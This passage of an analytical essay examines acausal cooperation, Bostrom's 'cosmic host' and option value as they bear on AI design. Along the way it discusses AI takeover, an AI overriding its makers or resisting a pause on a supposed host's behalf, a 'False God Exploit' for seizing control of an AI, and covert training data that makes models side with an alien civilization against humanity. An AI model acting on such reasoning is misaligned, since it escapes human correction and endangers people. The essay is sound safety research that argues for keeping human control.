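Oesterheld suggests that everyone should maximize the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' values. Treutlein proves that otherwise someone could gain without anyone else losing. Choosing the weights is difficult. One option is to rescale everyone's values so that they vary by the same amount, then add them up, but this can leave some agents worse off than if they hadn't cooperated. Treutlein prefers the *Nash bargaining solution*, which picks the division that maximizes the product of each side's gains compared with no agreement. Under this rule, each person in the example spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values. Because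 a few plausible principles lead to this rule, agents who have never met might all expect one another to use it.

The full model allows for uncertainty about who else exists. Treutlein sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances, and gives each agent beliefs about how common the other types are. When there are many agents, what you do for your own values hardly counts, and the compromise is good for you if

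(chance that another agent is of a different type) × (what such an agent adds) > (chance that it is of your type) × (what such an agent stops adding).

Suppose the compromise leads each agent of a different type to produce 3 more units of what you value, and each agent of your own type to produce 5 fewer. If you think 70% of agents are of a different type, you expect to gain 2.1 units and lose 1.5 per agent, so joining is worthwhile. If you think only 40% are, you expect to gain 1.2 and lose 3, so joining is not worthwhile.

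The gains can shrink quickly as each type becomes less confident that the other is common. In one example, two types have equal resources, and quadrupling spending doubles the value produced. If each thinks half of all agents are of the other type, the best compromise makes both 41% better off. If each thinks only a quarter are, each spends just 10% of its resources on the other's values and gains about 5%. The gains fall this quickly because the belief affects both how much each type should give and how much it can expect to receive. Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly when returns are logarithmic.

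His model leaves two problems open. The Nash solution measures gains from what would happen without an agreement, and it isn't clear what that means among agents who never negotiate. The obvious baseline is everyone pursuing their own values, but agents reasoning about a hypothetical negotiation might also take threats into account, since threatening to do something worse can sometimes get an agent a better deal in an ordinary negotiation.

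Smaller groups may also do better by making their own compromise. Two types that cooperate can harm a third if they help each other at the expense of something the third values. Treutlein shows that every compromise might then either leave someone no better off than acting alone or give some group a reason to leave.

The proofs about stability, and many of the other results, assume that value adds up across universes. Average utilitarian values don't, so an AI that held them couldn't rely on these results. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden looks for a joint policy that shares the gains fairly when some agents' choices are stronger evidence than others'. To follow such a policy, an AI would have to estimate how much influence distant strangers think they have over one another, so it could have good reason to cooperate and still know very little about how much to give.

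### Other reasons for doubt

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives a strict causal decision theorist almost no reason to cooperate. Nguyen and Aldred reply that several non-causal decision theories support cooperating with a near-copy, so ECL doesn't depend on evidential decision theory. They also mention Riché's argument that anyone unsure which theory is right should follow ECL, because the stakes are higher under evidential theory. They accept that this argument isn't a good reason for someone almost certain of causal theory to follow ECL, but they don't think such certainty is justified.

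Some people worry that ECL relies on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, which could justify almost anything. Whether it relies on them depends on how the probabilities are related. Suppose your choice has a one in 1,000 chance of making a difference to each of a million agents. If these chances are independent, you will almost certainly influence between 900 and 1,100 agents, so you aren't gambling. But if there is a 0.1% chance that you influence all of them and you otherwise influence none, you are betting on a long shot. Nguyen and Aldred think the second case is likely only for someone who is very confident in causal theory. It also seems likely for someone who is unsure whether distant agents reason in anything like the same way, since that doubt applies to all of them at once.

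An infinite universe makes it hard to add up the gains. If infinitely many copies of you each gain $1, the total is the same infinity as if they each gained $10, so simple addition gives no reason to prefer cooperating. Nguyen and Aldred answer that this is a problem for everybody, since an infinite universe already contains infinite happiness whatever anyone does. They add that some proposed solutions do rank the $10 case higher. This fairly answers the charge that ECL is uniquely flawed. But ECL depends on a very large world more than most plans do, so an AI that hadn't settled how to compare infinite outcomes would have particular reason to hesitate before relying on it.

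It may also be unclear which action counts as cooperating. Suppose a distant agent can give up $1 so that you get $10, and you can send it any amount. Should you send $1, $5 or nothing? You and the agent may even disagree about what doing nothing would look like, and so about the starting point. Nguyen and Aldred think such problems reduce the value of ECL without making it useless, though they know of unpublished arguments for the opposite view.

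### Whose values an AI would help

An AI that accepted ECL would pay more attention to values it doesn't share. Finnveden considers several groups that might hold such values, beginning with other people.

Suppose one faction on Earth wants to fill the future with happiness, and another mainly wants to prevent suffering. Each could spend its money on competing for influence or on something both want, such as preventing disasters. On some distant planet, the two factions' positions are probably reversed. If the first faction chooses the common project here, that is evidence that the second is choosing it there, where the first faction's values would otherwise have lost out. So each faction has a reason to compete less, to help the other when this takes little effort, and to avoid seriously harming the other's aims. Finnveden doesn't think this changes much in today's most important contests,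 such as those between AI companies, because they mostly aren't about ultimate values.

ECL would also give an AI a reason to care about the values of evolved aliens. Finnveden's best guess is that this makes influencing how AI treats alien civilizations 1.5 to 10 times as valuable, whether or not the AI ever meets them. The starting value may be small, however.

Preventing human extinction becomes slightly less urgent by comparison, because aliens would use some of the space we left. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL gave the values of a random alien civilization more than half the weight of our own. On the earlier figures, if an AI went from giving those values no weight to giving them half, preventing extinction would still be worth 68% of what it was before. The possibility of other civilizations already made preventing extinction less urgent, so an AI shouldn't count the same concern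 for aliens twice.

An AI might also favour values that are common across the universe over unusual ones. People's hopes for a good future may be complicated and peculiar to humans, while many kinds of agents may object to suffering. Suppose ten times as many agents share an AI's view of suffering as share its idea of a good future, but the AI's choices are half as strong as evidence about the first group as about the second. Under ECL, the value of reducing suffering relative to building that future then rises fivefold. This partly avoids DiGiovanni's objection, because a favour that many groups value can be worthwhile even if the correlation with each group is weak.

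Estimates of how much this matters vary widely. Oesterheld guesses that acting on ECL would benefit his values as much as if agents like him who share them had 1.5 to 5 times the resources. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, guessed that knowing what to do about ECL would be worth 5–10% as much as knowing how to align an AI, and later said that some of the numbers behind his guess were too low. Most of the benefit would disappear if DiGiovanni is right.

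### AIs with other values

Finnveden is less sure whether ECL gives us a reason to help misaligned AIs on other worlds. Their minds and circumstances are probably less like ours than those of evolved aliens, so our choices are weaker evidence about theirs. If that evidence were strong enough, an AI takeover on Earth would be slightly less bad, because the AI might pursue something that distant AIs valued. He expects this effect to be minor and isn't persuaded that it makes alignment work much less valuable.

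One could also try to influence what an AI would do if alignment failed. If it practised ECL, it might avoid conflicts with other civilizations, cooperate with distant ones, and even leave humanity a solar system. Leaving us a solar system would require distant agents who cared about preserving civilizations like ours and preferred this to anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources. As with the AI's reputation, this is too uncertain to make building an unsafe AI any more acceptable.

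Nguyen suggests that designers might make a misaligned AI more willing to cooperate by giving it goals with diminishing returns. Once it had secured much of what it wanted, it would lose little by using its remaining resources for others. But changes like this could backfire. A commenter on *Even if we lose, we win* warns that superintelligences with sophisticated decision theories might exploit civilizations with simpler ones, for instance by committing first to an unfair demand. If so, giving a misaligned AI a better decision theory could make it more dangerous to others. Finnveden thinks it is very hard to tell which changes to misaligned AIs would do good and which would do harm.

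### Whether to choose an AI's decision theory now

For most questions about ECL, waiting looks sensible. Future people and AIs will know much more about what other civilizations might want, and they will decide what to do with galaxies. Finnveden therefore looks for mistakes that could be permanent. An AI might rush to make an irrevocable commitment before others do. It might also learn too much too soon. Under evidential decision theory, an agent can influence only what it doesn't yet know, so an AI that simulated thousands of alien civilizations might find that its choices were no longer evidence about any of them. Finnveden suggests that it might be wise to steer early AIs away from such questions until both the AIs and their makers can handle them better.

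Nguyen and Aldred see more reason to act early. People might build a misaligned AI, or an obedient one whose controllers forbid it to consider ECL. An AI with good values might also reason badly about a subject so unlike anything in its training. In each case, the chance to take part could be lost. They want AIs to be inclined to cooperate from the start, but accept that this work might take effort away from alignment.

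An advanced AI would not necessarily correct its own decision theory. Causal theory gives an AI no reason to become more cooperative towards distant agents, because they will never respond to the change. An AI that started with causal theory and used it to judge every replacement would therefore probably never adopt ECL, however intelligent it became.

Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, doubts that people can solve this by choosing a better theory for the AI. In a comment on Nguyen and Aldred's post, he thinks it unlikely, given the many open problems and slow progress on them, that anyone will solve them well enough in time to trust an AI with a theory written by humans. He would rather make sure the AI is good at philosophy and have it work out decision theory for itself before making any choice this important. In the terms of the last example, the AI would judge a new theory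 by the arguments for it, rather than just checking whether adopting it would be right under its present theory.

Nguyen largely agrees, and admits she has no exciting proposals for getting AIs to practise ECL. She suggests studying how training affects an AI's views about decision theory, so that designers can at least avoid locking in those views by accident. Carlsmith, whom Buhler quotes, is more pessimistic about acting soon. He suspects that any attempt to cooperate across the universe with our present understanding would look very misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind it turned out to be right.

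Wei Dai's alternative seems better than building ECL into an AI now, because a mistaken theory could affect every galaxy the AI reached. But designers would have to train an AI to be good at philosophy, and nobody yet knows how to do that or how to check whether it worked. People can check proofs and test predictions, but they might struggle to tell an AI that reasons well about decision theory from one that is merely persuasive.

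## Deferring to the norms of more powerful civilizations

Evidential cooperation treats distant agents as partners who can benefit one another. But some may be so much older and more capable that they have already settled on rules, and an AI from Earth would then be a newcomer deciding whether to follow those rules. Bostrom thinks that such an authority, which he calls the cosmic host, probably exists, and that we should build AI that respects its norms. The later steps of his argument are much weaker than the early ones.

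### Why there might be a host

The host could consist of simulators, very advanced civilizations somewhere in a large enough universe, civilizations in other universes, or a god. If you gave these possibilities invented probabilities of 20%, 60%, 10% and 5%, and treated them as independent, the chance that at least one is true would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 73%. Someone who accepts SIA should assign a higher probability, because SIA favours universes with more observers.

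Bostrom also counts any superintelligence that humans later create as part of the host. This makes it easier for a host to exist, but if the host is something we haven't built yet, we can't learn much from it about how to build it.

Bostrom thinks that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics could change what we believe about our own situation without changing what an impartial agent should do. Suppose a quantum coin toss decides whether there will be a simulator who creates a million copies of people like us. If only one outcome happens, and we set SIA aside, there is about a 50% chance that we are simulated. If both outcomes happen in different branches, simulated people outnumber the others by about a million to one, so we are almost certainly simulated. But the expected number of simulated people, weighting each branch by its probability, is half a million in both cases.

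This first step is the strongest. It says little about conduct, however, because a host could exist and take no interest in us.

### Why its preferences might matter here

A host may not control our region. It may be too far away to reach us, or it may have reasons not to interfere. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject a serum that would guarantee it, but they want the child to choose freely. Simulators, or a god, might likewise want us to choose freely.

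The host might care about our welfare for its own sake. Its members might also care about our choices because of how other members respond to them. If one member treats another better or worse based on a prediction of what we will do, the other has a reason to want us to behave in a particular way. The host could also influence us indirectly, by doing more of what we value in its own region if it predicts that we will respect its wishes in ours. This would influence only agents that accept the kind of reasoning behind cooperation with distant strangers.

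If many powerful civilizations have preferences like these, they may have arrived at common norms. Bostrom allows for every degree of agreement, from a host whose members are at war with each other to one with a single will. Even enemies might share some norms, as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting.

He then gives prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The prudential reason is that the host's response might affect us. One moral reason is that morality might partly consist of these norms. Another is that we might owe the host the consideration that a guest owes a household, or that a strong passenger in a sleeping compartment owes the others who have asked to keep the window open. Finally, if there are moral facts, beings who know far more than we do about everything else probably know more about those too.

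A passenger who complies with a request has heard it, and a guest can ask about the house rules, but we don't know what a more powerful civilization wants, or whether it wants anything from us. The argument for deferring to such a civilization because of its moral knowledge also has a gap, since it could know the moral facts and ignore them.

Bostrom notices a problem with relying on prudence. An agent that respects norms only because it doesn't know its own position could lose that reason as it learns more. If an AI respects norms for fear of simulators and later becomes sure that there are none, it would have no reason to continue unless its designers had also given it moral reasons to respect others.

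### The kind of AI a host would want

Bostrom concludes that we should build superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen. It would use some resources for its own purposes, contribute to others' projects, and perhaps help to settle conflicts within the host. It also wouldn't insist on its own idea of how to divide influence fairly. He lists possible rules such as one vote per civilization, one per person or one per joule of free energy, which would give very different amounts of influence to an AI that held many galaxies and contained few individuals.

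He suggests that a host would care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about exactly what it values. How cooperative it is may depend on its decision theory and on how easily its goals can be satisfied. Most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of 100. An AI with similar preferences would have less reason to fight.

Suppose an AI could claim 20 billion galaxies, and a rival offers to let it keep a tenth of them. If it refuses, the two go to war, and the AI ends up with either all the galaxies or just one. An AI that values every galaxy equally should fight if its chance of winning is above 10%. But suppose it values each tenfold increase in galaxies equally. Going from one galaxy to 2 billion is then worth 90% as much to it as going from one to 20 billion, so it should accept the offer unless its chance of winning is above 90%.

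Bostrom adds that giving an AI modest goals could be technically easier than aligning it fully with what humans want. That would be useful to know if alignment looked likely to fail. But modest goals mainly benefit the AI's neighbours. An AI that wanted only one galaxy could still take ours and kill everyone on Earth to make sure of keeping it.

The interests of the host and of humanity could conflict even more directly. Bostrom considers the possibility that most members of the host are AIs that escaped their makers' control, and that nearly all such AIs have the same goal. The host might then prefer that alignment fail on Earth as well, since it would gain another member with that goal. Designers who deferred to the host without limit would have a reason to botch alignment on purpose. This seems to me a decisive objection to unlimited deference, though not to the more modest attitude that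 Bostrom recommends.

### Whether a host would object to a pause

If the host can't reach our region, a superintelligence built here may be its best chance of influencing what happens here. Humans have little idea what the host wants and little power beyond their own planet, but a superintelligence might work out the host's norms and have the means to act on them. One fully devoted to the host could even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer that. So Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, and may disfavour delays that make it much more likely that we never do.

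He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures. Competitors will eventually catch up, which limits how long this pause can last. In the other, campaigners persuade governments to ban advanced AI models worldwide. During the ban, public opinion may harden and enforcement agencies may grow, so this pause is more likely to become permanent.

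Even if he is right about the two pauses, the host's view of them depends on what the delay does to the AI's character. Suppose that to the host a cooperative superintelligence is worth 1, a quarrelsome one −1, and none at all 0:

| | Chance that we ever build one | Chance that it is cooperative | Expected value to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 95% | 50% | 0 |
| Pause | 85% | 60% | 0.17 |
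| No pause | 95% | 90% | 0.76 |
| Pause | 85% | 92% | 0.71 |

In the first pair of rows, the host should welcome the pause even though it makes a permanent failure to build superintelligence three times as likely. In the second pair, it should object. The difference depends on how timing affects an AI's character, which Bostrom calls "very unclear". His argument therefore gives designers no good reason to hurry. An AI that resisted a pause on the host's behalf would be guessing what the host wants, based on another guess about the effect of timing, and people on Earth would bear the risk.

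### If someone is running our world

Of the members of a host, simulators are the most likely to be able to affect an AI. If there are nine simulated histories like ours for every real one, then without other evidence we should put our chance of being simulated at about 90%. The chance is much lower if few civilizations become able to run such simulations, or if the ones that can have no interest in doing so. Bostrom used to put the probability at 20–30%, but he avoids giving a figure in the 2025 version of his answers to common questions.

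Even a modest probability of being in a simulation could be enough to justify an AI's restraint. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a simulation. Restraint would lose it 10 units of value if the world is real, so the expected loss is 8. If the world is simulated, the simulators might give it 1,000 units or take 1,000 away, depending on what it does. Let *r* be the chance that they reward restraint minus the chance that they punish it. Restraint is then worthwhile if 0.2 × 1,000 × *r* is greater than 8, which means *r* must be above 4%.

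The AI has very little evidence about *r*. Simulators might be testing whether AIs are kind to weaker beings (the hope behind the earlier argument that an AI might spare its makers), but they could equally be looking for the most ruthless AI or studying something else. Much depends on their purposes. In Bostrom's example, delaying superintelligence may save the simulators computing power if the simulation will stop on a fixed date, but it makes them run the simulation for longer if it will stop when superintelligence arrives.

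The threshold also falls as the stakes rise. If the possible reward were a million units instead of 1,000, an *r* of 0.004% would be enough. Large enough stakes could make almost any story decisive, as with Riché's case for evidential theory.

An AI that is nearly sure it is simulated may still do best to act as though it isn't. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated copies of an AI for each real one, all making the same choice. Each simulated copy can affect only a simulated Earth, while the real one can affect 20 billion galaxies. If the AI cares about the combined effects of its copies' choices, nearly all of what is at stake depends on the real one. Anthropic decision theory recommends weighing choices this way, which means the simulation argument should change an AI's conduct much less than its beliefs.

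### How such norms could form

The most detailed response to Bostrom is *What can we say about the cosmic host*, published in March 2026. It describes his argument as a ladder of five steps, each of which depends on the ones below. Advanced civilizations must be rational in a sense that lets us reason about them. Some of them must be able to coordinate on a very large scale. They must have stable preferences about the cosmos, those preferences must give us moral or prudential reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each step has an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has a 33% chance of holding. If each has a 50% chance, that falls to 3%.

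It is doubtful that other civilizations would reason as we do. On Earth, octopuses, slime moulds and insect swarms all behave in ways that suit their surroundings, and none of them reasons as we do. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has argued that evolution doesn't tend to produce human-like intelligence. Civilizations that travel between galaxies must at least be good at engineering, so the doubt is mainly about whether they would share anything like our ideas of agreement and obligation.

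The critique then describes three ways in which norms could form:

| How norms form | What this requires | When it could apply to an AI from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Contact: civilizations meet, and make and enforce agreements | Roughly equal power, and promises that hold across great distances | In shared reach |
| Influence: a civilization shapes what others do without ruling them | Influence takes fewer resources than conquest | In shared reach, or in a simulation |
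| Correlation: civilizations that never meet adopt the same policy because they reason alike | Similar decision theories and good models of one another | Whenever unreachable others exist |

Norms that form through contact would probably be limited to what neighbours can check. A civilization might see that no fleet was gathering at its border, but it could hardly see what its neighbour did with galaxies a billion light-years beyond that border. A much stronger civilization could impose its rules. By the critique's definition, this would be domination rather than a norm, because a norm exists only where several parties expect one another to comply. An AI might still obey a dominant neighbour out of prudence, but Bostrom's moral reasons for deferring would be weaker.

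On Earth, great powers have often influenced other countries without governing them. Influence may be less attractive across intergalactic distances, because a civilization would have to wait hundreds of millions of years to learn whether its influence had worked.

If there are no other civilizations within our reach and nobody is simulating us, the only remaining basis for deference is that our decisions correlate with those of civilizations elsewhere. The earlier objection to evidential cooperation also applies here, since agents may correlate mostly with others who share their values. There might then be many small groups with different norms and no host in Bostrom's sense.

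Many civilizations, such as those that hide or sleep, may also not want to influence anyone. Others might leave young civilizations alone because they value variety. If the host's members are a small fraction of all advanced civilizations, it is hard to see why their preferences should bind the rest.

### Following rules that nobody has read

Even if a host exists and has norms, an AI still has to work out what they are. In a 2022 manuscript, Bostrom guessed that we should avoid harming whatever the host is likely to care about, look for cooperation that benefits everyone, secure resources that could later come under the host's norms, and be modest and willing to learn. These guesses can conflict. For example, securing resources could mean taking galaxies that others would have reached, which might not be modest.

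The critique proposes a minimal set of norms that thoughtful, cooperative agents might accept whatever they are made of. Such an agent would

- keep its picture of the world accurate and avoid deceiving itself;
- give some weight to every being whose welfare matters;
- put the prevention of extreme suffering first;
- compromise with others to the extent that its choices are linked to theirs;
- prefer choices that it can reverse.

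The list is sensible but partly circular. It covers only agents that are reflective, cooperative and concerned about distant places, and agents chosen for those qualities will naturally agree about a good deal. Even among them, the priority on suffering is controversial, as acknowledged in the critique. Another concern in the critique is that a universe that met all five norms might lack everything that people would find worth living for, such as friendship, play or discovery.

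Designers would want most of what is on the list from an AI even if there were no host. Deference changes what the AI does only when the host would want something that the AI and its makers otherwise reject, and a wrong guess about the norm does the most damage in those cases. If the host is as likely to want a galaxy full of life as an untouched one, deference gives the AI no reason to choose either.

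The critique suggests giving the host's norms a small weight at first and increasing it as the AI gets more evidence that they exist and of what they are. That seems reasonable for choices where the AI gives up little. For example, it could let a guess about the norms decide between two settlement designs that its makers thought equally good. It would need far better evidence to overrule its makers.

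It is unclear what would count as evidence about these norms. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to understand them better than we can, but reasoning alone cannot reveal whether other civilizations exist. Some of the evidence has to come from observation, such as finding another civilization or measuring the shape of space. If an AI reported that it had worked out the norms by pure reasoning, people would find this as hard to check as its views on decision theory.

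### Who would speak for the host

Someone who persuaded an AI that they knew the host's wishes could gain a great deal of control over it, because the AI would think it was obeying the highest authority. Sincere believers may well disagree about what that authority wants. *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), by a religious transhumanist, treats Bostrom's paper as a sign that atheism is becoming hard to sustain for people who expect humans to merge with AI. It argues that nobody can coherently trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. Bostrom includes a deity among the possible hosts, so his paper leaves room for this reading, but it leaves as much room for every other religion and for people who would invent a host because it was useful to them.

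An AI should start from the fact that false claims to speak for the host are easy to make. Suppose one in a million such claims is true, and a messenger offers evidence that is 1,000 times as likely to come from a genuine messenger as from an impostor. The chance that this messenger is genuine is still only about one in 1,000. Better evidence is conceivable, at least from simulators, who could presumably rearrange the stars in front of everyone. A private revelation to one AI, or to the company that trains it, would be much less convincing.

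The AI could also make the claim itself. It might sincerely conclude that the host required something its makers had forbidden, or it might use the host as an excuse, and an outside observer couldn't tell the difference. Designers can deal with all of these cases by having the AI treat any conclusion about the host as information to report. The AI could argue for its view of the norms, and people could decide how to respond, but the conclusion wouldn't give the AI or anyone else permission to override human control.

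Waiting for good evidence of the host's norms makes the AI a worse cosmic citizen if the host is real and wants obedience now. But the host would lose little from the delay, because the AI and its makers can start following the norms once they have that evidence, as long as they haven't done anything permanent.

### An experiment with language models

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a companion project to the critique, tested whether instructions could make existing language models side with the host. The instructions were a constitution, a document that describes how an AI should think and behave. It began as 37 clauses modelled on an early constitution from the AI company Anthropic. Six simulated delegates then proposed amendments to each clause. Five represented established moral traditions, such as Kantian ethics and a school of Buddhism, and the sixth represented the host. Another model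 merged the amendments into a single document twice, once assuming a 10% chance that the host and its norms existed and once assuming a 90% chance.

Each model then answered 30 moral dilemmas, which language models had written using ideas from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. For each dilemma, the model chose between an answer that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first and one that followed the host's presumed wishes. Most models answered the full set three times.

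With no constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's side 18% of the time. The 90% constitution raised this to 35%, while the 10% constitution lowered it by 15 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the host's side only 7% of the time without a constitution, and the 90% constitution raised this by 3 points. Claude Opus 4.5's focus on human welfare fell by 18 points, but most of that shift went to reducing suffering and only 4 points went to the host.

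The project also tried a constitution that never mentioned the host, aliens or simulations. The remaining text was mostly advice to choose policies as though similar agents everywhere would choose the same ones. This decision-theory constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points, more than the constitution about the host did. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, moved 26 points with the decision-theory constitution and 12 with the one about the host.

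One interpretation is that Gemini was following the decision theory rather than reacting to talk of a host. To check this, the project used questions based on Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a second box, containing $1,000, alone. An evidential reasoner takes just the closed box, since doing so is a sign that the million is there. A causal reasoner takes both, since the money is already in place. This is how much the 90% constitution changed each model's answers:

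| Model | Shift towards the host in the dilemmas | Shift towards evidential answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 points | +29 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +4 points | +12 points |
| GPT-5.1 | Slightly away from the host | +6 points |

The same model moved furthest on both tests. But Claude Opus 4.5 became more evidential in its answers and still hardly deferred to the host.

### How much the experiment can show

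With only 30 dilemmas, a 17-point shift is equivalent to about five dilemmas changing, and a 3-point shift to about one. The gap between Gemini's 17 and 25 points is equivalent to two or three. Running each dilemma three times measures a model's consistency, but it doesn't make up for the small number of dilemmas.

That gap has another possible explanation. The constitution about the host gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering and included protections for human welfare, and the decision-theory version left out both. In a dilemma called "The Empathy Engine", some models sided with the host when they had no constitution but chose to reduce suffering when they had the 90% constitution, citing its priority on preventing severe suffering. So Gemini may have moved further with the decision-theory constitution partly because less in it competed with the host.

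Some answers do look like reasoning. In the same dilemma, a version of the model Qwen3 that writes out a long chain of thought before answering produced the argument that tolerating torture would destroy the trust on which cooperation between civilizations depends. The version that answers immediately still sided with the host. However, language models wrote the dilemmas and the constitutions, much of the material resembles fiction in the models' training data, and a fluent argument may only be an imitation of other arguments.

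To find better evidence, a follow-up called *Activation Space Viewer* displays the internal activity of Qwen3-32B for 350 pairs of answers, each with one evidential and one causal answer. If the two kinds of answer produce different activity, the model might be distinguishing the two theories, or the difference might only reflect the answers' wording. A stronger test would be to change that activity directly and see whether the model then sides with the host more often.

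The project's staged conversations are less systematic, but they are relevant to deference. Claude Opus 4.1, assigned to defend Bostrom's view in a debate with another copy of itself, had largely conceded by the 24th turn. In another discussion, Gemini described a "False God Exploit", in which deference to a host would let an attacker take control. In two panel discussions that used the 10% constitution, Gemini insisted that the document expressed far more confidence in the host than it did, even though the other models quoted the actual wording. The problem later stopped appearing, so it may have been a quirk of that version. But a superintelligence that made a similar mistake about how much weight to give the host could do a great deal of harm.

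Each of these models had a constitution only in its prompt. Training on the same document might change a model more, or in different ways.

### What training does to these attitudes

Newer models have replaced all the ones in the experiment, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the newer models. More recent tests cover parts of the question. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (August 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 trials. This theory, like evidential decision theory, recommends cooperating with a twin. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that models cooperate more when told that the other agent is more like them.

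Such agreement doesn't necessarily reflect careful reasoning. An informal check, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, also found that the major models all gave the same answer to Newcomb's problem, and suggests that they may have learned it from people who write about decision theory online.

Training can also push a model the other way. The August study trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy earned 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1. The training compared each answer with 15 others to the same question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator averages −0.07 points against the others and a defector averages 1.07. The training then rewards defection, even though every copy would score higher if all cooperated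 than if all defected.

Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked in the abstract. On a set of 130 decision-theory questions, 24 of its answers moved from evidential to causal and two moved the other way. The study used a setup designed to make the effect easy to see, and ordinary training may have a much weaker effect. But if Gemini's deference did depend on its decision theory, training unrelated to aliens could unintentionally make a model more or less deferential.

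Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar side effect in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They searched for ordinary-looking training data that changes how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. One of their eight target behaviours was siding with a more advanced civilization against humanity, as the collaborators do in Cixin Liu's *Three-Body* novels. The small model they started with rarely did this, scoring below 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found more than 500 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that raised the score.

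The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. But across all eight behaviours, 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried. When 21 machine-learning researchers read samples of the data and guessed which behaviour it would produce, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best result from a language model was 86%.

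A developer could accidentally make an AI more willing to side with a superior civilization, and someone who wanted power over the AI could do it deliberately, with data that most experts would judge harmless. Reading the AI's constitution wouldn't reveal this. Designers would have to test the trained model after each round of training, using cases in which a supposed host civilization and the people responsible for the AI want different things.

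## Keeping options open

Waiting is the better option for several of the choices discussed so far. An AI should answer the main questions before it launches probes, and its designers should hold off on building in a decision theory or a duty to obey a cosmic host. In each case, people or the AI might know more later, and acting too soon could leave them unable to use what they learned. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open *option value*.

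Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. They called the extra value of not yet building on land *quasi-option value*, to distinguish it from an older idea that depended on people's dislike of risk. The OECD's guidance, *Quasi-option value*, gives the example of a forest that farmers could clear now or later. Nobody yet knows whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way.

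If the two cases are equally likely, a binding promise to keep the forest is worth 190. Waiting to find out which case holds is worth 230, because the owner can then keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one. So clearing the forest today makes sense only if doing so is worth more than 230. An owner who ignored the chance to learn would clear it for anything above 190.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the general reason for keeping options open. Let *A* and *B* be the uncertain values of two later uses. Someone who learns both values before choosing can expect to get the larger one, which is worth E[max(*A*, *B*)] on average. Someone who chooses before learning them can expect only the larger of the two averages, max(E[*A*], E[*B*]), which is never more. Option value in this sense is therefore never negative, even for someone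 who doesn't mind risk. Waiting can still be a mistake if it loses more than the knowledge is worth.

### How much there must be to learn

Suppose an AI can fill a region with new life or leave it untouched, and can't reverse the choice. Filling it is worth 10 in one state of the world and 0 in the other, while leaving it untouched is worth 0 in the first state and 10 in the second. The two states are equally likely, so committing to either choice now has an expected value of 5.

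Waiting loses a fraction *δ* of the region's value and reveals the true state with probability *r*. If the AI learns the state it gets 10, and if it doesn't it has to guess and expects 5. Waiting is therefore worth

(1 − *δ*) × (10*r* + 5(1 − *r*)) = 5(1 − *δ*)(1 + *r*),

which is more than 5 when *r* is greater than *δ*/(1 − *δ*). If waiting loses a tenth of the value, the chance of learning has to be above 11%. If it loses a millionth, which is more than a century of delay would lose in galaxies, a chance of about one in a million is enough.

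The 10 cancels out, so the threshold is the same for one galaxy as for 20 billion. If the AI discovered that others would take 95% of the reachable universe, it would have much less at stake, but that alone wouldn't change whether it should wait.

Even odds are the best case for waiting. An AI that is already 90% sure of the state can commit now and expect 9, so perfect knowledge would add only 1. If its confidence is *p*, then *r* has to be greater than *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × *p*/(1 − *p*):

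| Share lost by waiting | AI is 50% sure | AI is 90% sure | AI is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 1 in a million | 9 in a million | 99 in a million |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | Never worth waiting |
| 10% | 11% | Never worth waiting | Never worth waiting |

An AI that was 99.9999% sure a permanent action was right would see no reason to wait, even if waiting lost only a millionth of the value at stake. Option value is therefore poor protection against an overconfident AI. Designers who want such an AI to wait need a rule that doesn't depend on its confidence, such as requiring people's agreement before it does anything permanent.

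Option value can also matter less than counting everyone's interests properly. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified keeping more forest, but made less difference than the value placed on the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Similarly, an AI could keep its options open for thousands of years and then ignore the interests of neighbouring civilizations when it decides.

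### Acts that are hard to undo

Reversibility is a matter of degree, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. A forest may grow back after farmers leave, though with different species in it. Three acts that an AI might consider are much harder to reverse: making its values permanent, using up resources, and wiping out a species or a culture. The existence of other civilizations affects each differently.

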